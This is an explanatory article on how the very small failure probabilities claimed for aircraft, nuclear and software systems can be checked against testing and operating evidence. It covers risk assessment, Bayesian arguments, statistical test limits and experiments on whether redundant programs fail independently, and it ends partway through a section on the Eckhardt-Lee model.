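# Checking the Failure Probabilities of Complex New Systems Against Evidence

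## What a failure probability is and what could check it

A failure probability is the chance that a system fails in a stated way, per hour, per use or per mission, under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators assign these probabilities to aircraft controls, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and more recently to self-driving cars and other AI systems. The probabilities are often very small, and someone usually has to settle on one before the system has run for long. A few years of operation provide little evidence about a failure that is predicted to happen once in 100,000 years.

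The best-known example comes from civil aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, defines "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

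A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours makes sense for a fleet, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that this limit leaves a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime. (This is correct if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, which gives the fleet about 100 million hours.) An aircraft also has many systems that could fail this badly. If the regulator instead allowed each system one catastrophic failure per ten million hours, the same fleet could expect about ten disasters from each.

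The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, an older European counterpart of the American guidance, gives the derivation. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. Nobody can compare a design with that total until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft, so the authorities assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions of this severity, and gave each an equal share of the total.

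The FAA itself treats the number cautiously. It does not use the number as a goal for the accident rate, and it accepts a calculated value up to three times as high because data on component failures are rarely precise. With narrow exceptions, it also prohibits designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer believes that failure to be.

### Rates, demands and conditions of use

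The aviation requirement is a failure rate, a number of failures per hour. Rates suit systems that work continuously, such as flight controls. For systems that sit idle until something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a given occasion when it is needed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as one failure in 1,000 demands. Comparing that with an hourly rate requires knowing how often demands occur. At ten demands a year, it would mean one failure a century, or roughly one per million hours, which is about a thousand times laxer than the aviation figure.

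The kind of failure matters as much as the unit. The National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a railway signal. An incorrect "stop" once every 10,000 hours might be tolerable, since it only delays trains, while an incorrect "go" might be tolerable only once every 100 million hours. A single figure for the signal's reliability would hide this difference.

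Engineers call the conditions of use the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs and conditions a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. If the profile changes, a failure probability that was accurate can become wrong. The National Research Council recounts that the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket. When engineers reused it on Ariane 5, their assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

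### Why a program that never wears out can still have a failure probability

Many failures come from parts that break or wear out. Others come from design faults, which are mistakes built into every copy of a system. Software has only design faults, and this has led some people to deny that it can have a failure probability. A program that gives a wrong answer in some exact set of circumstances will give it again whenever those circumstances recur, so on this view the program is either correct or incorrect. An engineer interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalled that many experts thought this way, and that contractors said their software did not fail.

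Littlewood replies that design faults are fixed, but the timing of the inputs that trigger them is uncertain. For example, a flight-control program might miscalculate only when two sensors disagree by a certain amount while the flaps are moving. The error is there on every flight, but nobody can predict on which flight those conditions will next occur together. Littlewood therefore concludes that design faults need the same probabilistic measures as broken parts.

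Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), put this into a formula. Let p be the chance that the program fails on any one input, and let K inputs arrive per unit of time. If p stays constant, the chance of at least one failure by time t is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp) when p is small.

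A flight-control program might process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of failure over that flight to stay at one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input, p, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or fewer than three failures per million billion inputs.

The value of p depends on how often real use produces the inputs that cause failure, which testers call the failure region. Counting the faults does not give p. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) points out that one fault can create many separate failure regions and several faults can share a single one. Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In data on large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers can estimate p by drawing inputs at random, but *Bounding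 Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) notes that conclusions about reliability then hold only if the test inputs follow an accurate operational profile.

The one-in-a-billion figure also largely excludes design faults. The Joint Aviation Authorities considered it infeasible to assess the number or kind of software errors that remain after testing, so they set no figure for them. The FAA instead asks for "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous where failure would be worse. Such a process may well produce good software, but it doesn't measure the failure rate, and the National Research Council found "no scientific basis" for inferring from it that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini object to exempting design faults because, if the requirement comes from an analysis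 of risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure.

### How analysts build up a small probability

Analysts can't estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by counting past cases. Instead, they usually use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios and combines the probabilities of the events in each to calculate the probability of an accident. The first PRA came out of the nuclear industry. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed calculating the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combining them.

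In a small invented example, a plant needs electricity to cool itself. It normally draws power from the grid and has two backup generators, either of which is enough. Batteries cover a few hours if both generators fail.

The analyst starts with an event tree, which begins with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. In this example, the starting event is a loss of grid power, which happens on average 0.1 times a year. The tree branches on whether backup power comes on, and again on whether the grid returns before the batteries run out. We assume the grid fails to return in time in 20% of cases.

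An analyst calculates the chance that backup power fails using a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. Each of the two generators fails to start with probability 0.02. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent events that must all happen, so if the generators fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Contaminated fuel in the shared tank, which has probability 0.0001, would also stop both. When any one of several combinations is enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a close approximation when the numbers are small. This gives a 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005 chance of no backup power.

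That number goes back into the event tree:

| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.1 × 0.9995 | about 0.1 |
| No generator runs, grid returns in time | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.8 | 0.00004 |
| No generator runs, grid returns too late: accident | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.2 | 0.00001 |

The result is one accident in 100,000 years from this cause. The analyst repeats the calculation for burst pipes, fires and every other starting event on the list, then adds up the frequencies in the accident rows.

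Aviation uses the same arithmetic. One worked case in the FAA's guidance pairs a part that fails once in ten million hours, during a flight of two and a half hours, with a hidden failure that occurs four times per million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The probabilities are 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻³, and their product is exactly one in a billion. Both inputs are far larger than the output, so far less experience is enough to estimate them. (The FAA would reject this design anyway, because it does not let such a hidden failure be present more than one time in 1,000.)

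Multiplying the probabilities is also the weakest step in such a calculation, because it assumes that the failures are independent. Similar parts often fail together for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on parallel lines with the same design, manufacture, workload and environment, which fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest. In the invented plant, suppose that one in ten failures of a generator has a cause that also stops the other. The accident frequency then rises almost fivefold, though each generator is as reliable as before. The 0.2 for the grid may be wrong for a similar reason, because a flood that disables the generators may also keep the power lines down for longer. Programs written separately to back each other up may also fail together, and experiments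 have tested whether their failures are independent.

### Counting accidents instead

Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, call this built-up kind of estimate "synthetic" and contrast it with an actuarial estimate, which comes from counting outcomes without modelling how they arise. Their actuarial example is the risk of dying in a car. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and analysts can break the figure down by region, hour or make of car. Someone with no statistics and little experience of driving could try to build the same number from a list of scenarios, such as a drowsy driver nearing a red light as another car enters the junction from the side. That person might later find that the list had left out quite a bit, such as drunkenness.

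An actuarial estimate includes the effects of unforeseen causes, bad management and skipped maintenance, because all of these contributed to the accidents counted. But it requires past accidents, or at least a great deal of exposure, and a new system has neither. The analyst then has to use the record of a reference class, a set of past cases taken as evidence about the new one. For a new rocket, the class might be all rockets, all first flights, or earlier rockets from the same manufacturer, and each choice can give a different answer. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two possible errors: the sample may misrepresent the class, or the new system may not belong in it. More data of the same sort can correct only the first. They add that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

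### Chance, ignorance and evidence

Any failure probability is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation is the scatter in outcomes that would remain even if everyone knew the true failure rate. At exactly one failure per billion hours, some fleets would have an accident and most would not. Epistemic uncertainty, which experience can reduce, comes from lack of knowledge, such as doubt about whether the rate really is one per billion hours or whether the risk model has left something out. A calculated probability of 0.00001 may describe only chance variation, and Youngblood and Dezfuli advise readers to presume that extremely low failure probabilities carry large uncertainties.

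Bayesian statistics can express the second kind and revise it. Before seeing the new evidence, the assessor writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown number. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the values that made the evidence more likely, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to a development method that has always succeeded so far. If the assessor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n successes in n projects the posterior probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. A prior more confident of success would give a lower chance of failure, but the assessor would have to justify that confidence.

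### Three verdicts

A record of tests or operation can refute a claimed failure probability, support it, or merely be consistent with it. The record refutes the claim if such a record would be very unlikely were the claim true. It supports the claim if such a record would be very unlikely were the true probability materially higher than claimed. If neither condition holds, the record is merely consistent with the claim. The threshold for "very unlikely" is a convention, commonly one chance in twenty.

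If a particular system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, as claimed, the fleet's 100 million flight hours should produce at most 0.1 failures on average. Two failures would refute the claim, since the chance of two or more would be at most about one in 200. One failure would count against the claim without refuting it, since the chance of at least one could be as high as about one in ten. A record with no failures would be consistent with the claim but would not support it, because a system ten times worse would have a better than one-in-three chance of the same record. Supporting the claim would take billions of failure-free hours. But the same clean record would strongly support the weaker claim that the system fails no more than once in ten million hours, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below one in 20,000.

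So a short record can refute a very small failure probability but can hardly ever establish one. For manufacturers who argue that a single part will never fail catastrophically, the Joint Aviation Authorities held that service experience without such a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

The record must also cover the same failure, the same operational profile and the same version of the system. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde-era numbers because service has shown that the safety achieved with them is acceptable. That service record is evidence that fail-safe design, engineering judgement and calculation work together, but it provides much less evidence for any single one-in-a-billion figure in a manufacturer's analysis.

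Experience can also be enough to check the parts of a built-up estimate but not its total. If 100 plants like the invented one ran for 20 years, they would lose grid power about 200 times in total, enough to support or refute the assumed rate of 0.1 a year. Those outages, together with routine test starts, would also give a fair estimate of how often a generator fails. But over the same period, the model predicts only 0.1 cases across all the plants of both generators failing after a loss of grid power, and only 0.02 accidents. A record with neither would therefore be consistent with the accident figure but would not confirm it. Whether the figure is right would still depend on whether the generators fail independently and whether the list of scenarios is complete.

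## What testing without failure can show

The best possible test result is no failures. The longer the test ran, the more strongly that result supports a claimed failure rate.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). For a clean run to support the claim that the true rate is below r, at the usual threshold of one chance in twenty, e^(−rT) has to be 0.05 or less, so

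T ≥ ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

If a system runs for 3/r hours without failing, statisticians have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r per hour. For 99% confidence, it must run for 4.6/r hours. The same rule works for systems that act on demand, with demands in place of hours. The protection software at Sizewell B, which was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, would need about 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%.

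For one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours. An airliner that flies nine hours a day logs about 3,300 hours a year, so three billion hours is roughly 900,000 aircraft-years, or 900 years for a fleet of 1,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Boeing's count of 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide. If they all carried the same system, they would have to fly for about 33 years without a failure or a software change.

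A test of this length also rejects most systems that only just meet the requirement. A system that fails at exactly the rate r has a 5% chance of running for 3/r hours without failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A test plan that tolerates one failure rejects fewer good systems, but it takes about 4.7/r hours.

### From a clean record to a prediction

A 95% confidence level describes how often a bad system would pass the test. Littlewood and Strigini wanted the answer to a more direct question: after t₀ hours without failure, what is the chance that the system will survive another t hours? Answering it takes a prior over the unknown failure rate λ. They chose a flat one, which treats all rates as equally likely, to stand for an observer who knows nothing. After a clean test, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over that density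 gives

P(survive t more hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another million. An observer must see the system run for a billion hours without failure before the odds are even that it will run for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, because it gives as much weight to rates between 100 and 101 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one. A real assessor knows something about how engineers built the system and would start with a more favourable prior. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In their example, the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the developers can test for only 1,000 hours. One prior that leads to the desired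 conclusion gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before anyone has tested it. A test without failure raises this to 50%. With another prior that leads to the same conclusion, the chance starts at 49.9%.

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, whatever the prior. If T is the time to first failure, then

P(T > t₀ + t, given T > t₀) = P(T > t₀ + t) / P(T > t₀).

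To reach even odds that the system will last another million hours after it passes the 1,000-hour test, an assessor who was 90% sure it would pass must have started with a 45% chance that it would last that long. An assessor who expected the system to fail the test learns more from a pass. But to reach even odds, this assessor must also have believed from the start that a system that lasted 1,000 hours was as likely as not to last a million more. The test provides no evidence for that belief, because it stopped at 1,000 hours.

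Other evidence might help justify such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer with a good record whose new product also passes a long test. The record and the test together give more confidence than either alone, but the two researchers did not expect a dramatic improvement. Later researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on a single, fully specified prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of priors. This adds no test evidence, but it protects the assessor from a conveniently optimistic choice of prior.

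### Waiting for failures

Butler and Finelli examined life testing, the traditional way to measure reliability, in which engineers run several copies of a system until a set number have failed. Their requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. That is about one failure per ten billion hours on average, ten times stricter than the airliner figure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
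|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli say that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Stopping at the first failure also gives a poor test. If the testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, they will more often than not accept one that is ten times as likely to fail as the requirement allows. To cut the risk of accepting the worse system to about 1%, they must wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

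Dividing the time by the number of copies assumes that an hour on one copy provides as much evidence as an hour on any other. Daniels and Tudor give a counterexample, a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. A thousand copies would give the testers 35 million hours without a failure and, by the 3/r rule, 95% confidence in a rate below one failure per 11.7 million hours, but all thousand would then fail on the same day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the date is an input to this program, and that statistical models do not usually justify confidence about an untried input. That is correct, but it helps only an assessor who already knows that the program depends on the date.

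### Finding and fixing faults

In practice, testing usually turns up faults, and programmers fix them. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the times between successive failures and estimates how long the latest version will run before it fails again. Littlewood and Strigini think these predictions are often accurate for modest levels of reliability, provided that the test inputs are representative of real use. Testers can check whether a model suits the program by comparing its earlier predictions with the failures that followed.

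They fitted such a model to failures found while testing a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Test time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If the same relationship continued, each further tenfold improvement would require about 80 times as much total testing. Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw such diminishing returns in their own work. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

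Most growth models also assume that every fix works. But a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. To be confident that the last fix did no damage, testers have to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. The 3/r rule applies again, with time counted from the last fix.

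Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach the aviation range by removing faults. They used failure data on six programs from an experiment that Nagel and Skrivan reported to NASA in 1982. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.00077 after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each fix cuts the probability about fourfold. After 23 fixes, the line reaches the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input that flight control requires. The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

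A line through six points is unreliable when extended over eleven further orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli assumed it would hold, to favor the growth models as much as possible. Their conclusion barely depends on the line, because the last fault that must be removed may cause failures only slightly more often than the requirement allows. Waiting for that fault to appear could then take almost as long as testing the requirement directly.

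### Faster tests

All these times assume that a test runs at the speed of real use. A system that receives inputs rarely could in principle be tested much faster. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement if each input takes a tenth of a second to test:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
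| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They thought this would seldom help. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, and slower systems usually do more computing on each input. Checking whether an answer is right can also take longer than producing it.

Computers have become far cheaper since then. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes running 320 automated test cases a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core machine can run 4.61 million cases in less than eight minutes. If none fails, that is enough for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million. If a program's whole input consists of three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, the machine can try all 134 million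 combinations within a day, which eliminates sampling error.

Most of the computing time in Ashmore's tests went on the oracle, an executable version of the formal specification used to decide whether each output was correct. Without the oracle, each core could run about a million cases a second. Three billion flight hours at ten inputs a second come to about 10¹⁴ inputs. Running them on 32 cores would take about 39 days without the oracle, but more than 300 years with it, at 320 a second per core.

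Even this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a flight-control program's response depends on what happened earlier in the flight, so each test has to be a realistic sequence of inputs. Ashmore accepts that real-time software is a hard case. To support a claim of one failure per million hours, he would require 4.61 million hours of testing, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

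### The oracle and the operational profile

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written twenty years after they submitted their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then matter more than the number of tests.

An oracle that misses one failure in ten at random does little harm, since testers can compensate by running the tests about 11% longer. Being unable to detect a whole class of failures is much worse, because more testing won't reveal them. This can happen if the oracle's author misread the requirements in the same way as the programmers.

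Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and otherwise expects it to fail once in 10,000 runs. The assessor also sees a 1% chance, whether or not the program is perfect, that the test oracle cannot detect the failure. After a million runs with no detected failure, the probability that the program is faulty is about one in 900, almost all of it from the case where the oracle cannot detect the failure. The chance that the next run fails is therefore about one in nine million. A billion more such runs would not change that figure, and only a better check of the oracle could lower it.

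The test inputs can mislead in a similar way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers two explanations besides reliability for a long run of successes: the inputs may all have been easy, or an error in the program that generates them may keep it from ever producing those that cause failure. The assessor needs other evidence to rule these out. A few failures can sometimes leave the assessor better placed than none, because a failure proves that the tests can reveal one.

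Even a well-made test generator can only sample the conditions its designers thought of. If one real input in a million is of a kind the tests never include, no number of tests can, by itself, support a failure probability below one in a million per input.

Daniels and Tudor go further and call the usual statistical model of software failure "fundamentally flawed". The model assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every run. They describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and works until the counter passes 65,535, when it is certain to fail. Ladkin answers that the model does not apply to these runs, because each starts from the state left by earlier runs. His example of software that fits the model is a simplified reactor shutdown device, which issues a command if a warning signal stays on for a set time. The device's memory is wiped between uses, and its environment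 is well understood after decades of experience.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a safety interlock with no memory, and Ladkin agrees that it does not suit the counter. They mainly differ over how many real systems meet the model's conditions. These conditions are hard to meet for the flight controls and operating systems that most need a very low failure rate.

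### Software "proven in use"

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, has an annex on software that has already run for years, whose operating hours might count as test hours. The standard defines four levels of reliability. For continuously operating systems, the lowest requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and the highest less than one per 100 million. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the 3/r rule to these limits and gets 300,000 failure-free hours for the lowest level and 300 million for the highest. The annex, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, requires ten times as many hours at 95% confidence, because it uses the stricter end of each level's range.

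Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records. In one typical case, a client wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, well over the 30 million hours that the calculation requires for the second-highest level. But the calculation is valid only if the new use presents the same inputs with the same frequencies, if someone noticed every past failure, and if nothing carried over from one run affects the next. For an operating system, one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its full sequence of inputs will probably never occur again.

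They give two examples of what can go wrong. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The operating record will usually contain no such episodes. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though every other input is the same as before. In the other example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals and that they had tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

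Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new input frequencies must be identical, not just similar. A difference can change the failure probability by no more than the share of inputs it affects, so if one input in a thousand differs, the probability can rise by at most one in a thousand. That increase could still be far too large for a claim of one in ten million, so their rule is close to right at the levels where the standard matters most.

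Updates cause another difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, points out that the software has to stay exactly the same throughout the record. It concludes that the conditions make the annex "all but inapplicable" to most software. A third edition of this part of the standard is forthcoming. According to IEC (2026), it rewords the annex and adds new explanations and examples, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026.

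Daniels and Tudor use a broader argument from experience to defend aviation's reliance on development assurance instead of a failure rate for software. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed under the industry's standard, DO-178C, or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. But even if the whole 2021 fleet had flown for all 30 years, it would have logged about 2.7 billion hours, slightly too few for 95% confidence in a rate of at most one loss per billion hours. The true total is smaller because the fleet has grown.

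The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. Daniels and Tudor count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 among these. Like aviation's wider safety record, the software record is better evidence for the process than for any new program's failure probability.

### No fixed ceiling

The lowest failure probability that testers can support depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they can afford. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to test than a distributed air traffic control system. Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini as having shown that nobody can establish a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 demands, but in 2011 the two denied having set any such limit and called the idea that one limit applies to every system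 "absurd". The limit of one in 10,000 for safety-critical software mentioned in their original paper came from guidelines for the British nuclear industry.

They also wanted assessors to state their confidence in each claim. For example, 300,000 failure-free hours give 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. The same record gives 26% confidence in a rate below one per million hours, and 3% in a rate below one per ten million. An assessor can report all three, and whoever approves the system can decide whether the evidence is good enough.

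Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. Sizewell B's whole protection system, including but not limited to the software, was allowed to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For the UK EPR, a newer British reactor design, the limit was one failure in a billion demands. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion simulated demands without a failure.

Some people had used the 1993 argument to defend aviation's approach, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected their reasoning that regulators cannot ask for an impossible demonstration. They argued that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, and that assessors could express this as a probability. But the industry had collected little data on how well its practices work, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. Where the evidence falls short,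 Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least for its first years of use. Some engineers have hoped to avoid the choice by running several separately written programs side by side, each tested to a modest level, but this works only if the programs rarely fail together.

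## Experiments on whether redundant programs fail independently

Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by installing spares, and in the 1970s computer scientists proposed a similar approach for software. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. By the 1980s, simpler systems with two programs were in service. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

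The appeal is easy to see in an example from Butler and Finelli. Three programs vote, each runs once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. The system fails only when at least two programs fail on the same run. If p is each program's failure probability and the programs fail independently, the chance of this on any run is

3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹² for p = 10⁻⁶.

That is about one failure in 93 million hours, although each program alone would fail about every 12 days. By the 3/r rule, testers could support the one-in-a-million figure for each program by running it for five weeks without a failure. Testing the whole system's figure directly would take about 32,000 years.

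If the programs do not fail independently, the multiplication is meaningless. Butler and Finelli put the possible failure probability of the same system anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour. (Their upper figure counts every failure of every program. Since two must fail together to outvote the third, the true maximum is about half that.)

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes as points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides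 whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. The researchers generated a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results. It failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been run on several million test cases. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about 20 years of operation.

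The programs turned out to be good. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. With these individual rates, independence predicts that two or more versions would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
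| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation that independence implies. They got 100.5, and any result above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program with this fault failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults that the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not simply reflect what one department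 taught.

Voting still reduced failures. In a later comparison, Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.004% for three-version systems, nearly twenty times lower than for a single version. But if the versions had failed independently, their individual rates imply that voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

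### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who had helped develop N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that it had measured a "casual programming process" by students, with too little testing and too small a problem, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control programs from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

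In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics had published fault counts but no failure rates for the flight-control programs, so nobody could tell whether those programs failed independently. Counting identical faults is not enough to tell, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code.

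Knight and Leveson also thought that the longer specification made the UCLA programs less diverse, because it told the teams which algorithms to use. Shimeall and Leveson had found in a study of eight programs that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Test writers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

The best evidence against the critics came from a repeat experiment by a NASA-led team that included Kelly. The team produced 20 versions at four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. However, neither study used professional programmers, and both used small programs. Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might give different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer joint failures. One of their participants had more than ten years' professional experience, and that person's program failed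 on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none. The dispute went on for years. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic".

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers don't copy each other or make the same mistake.

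They imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on it. If a developer picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

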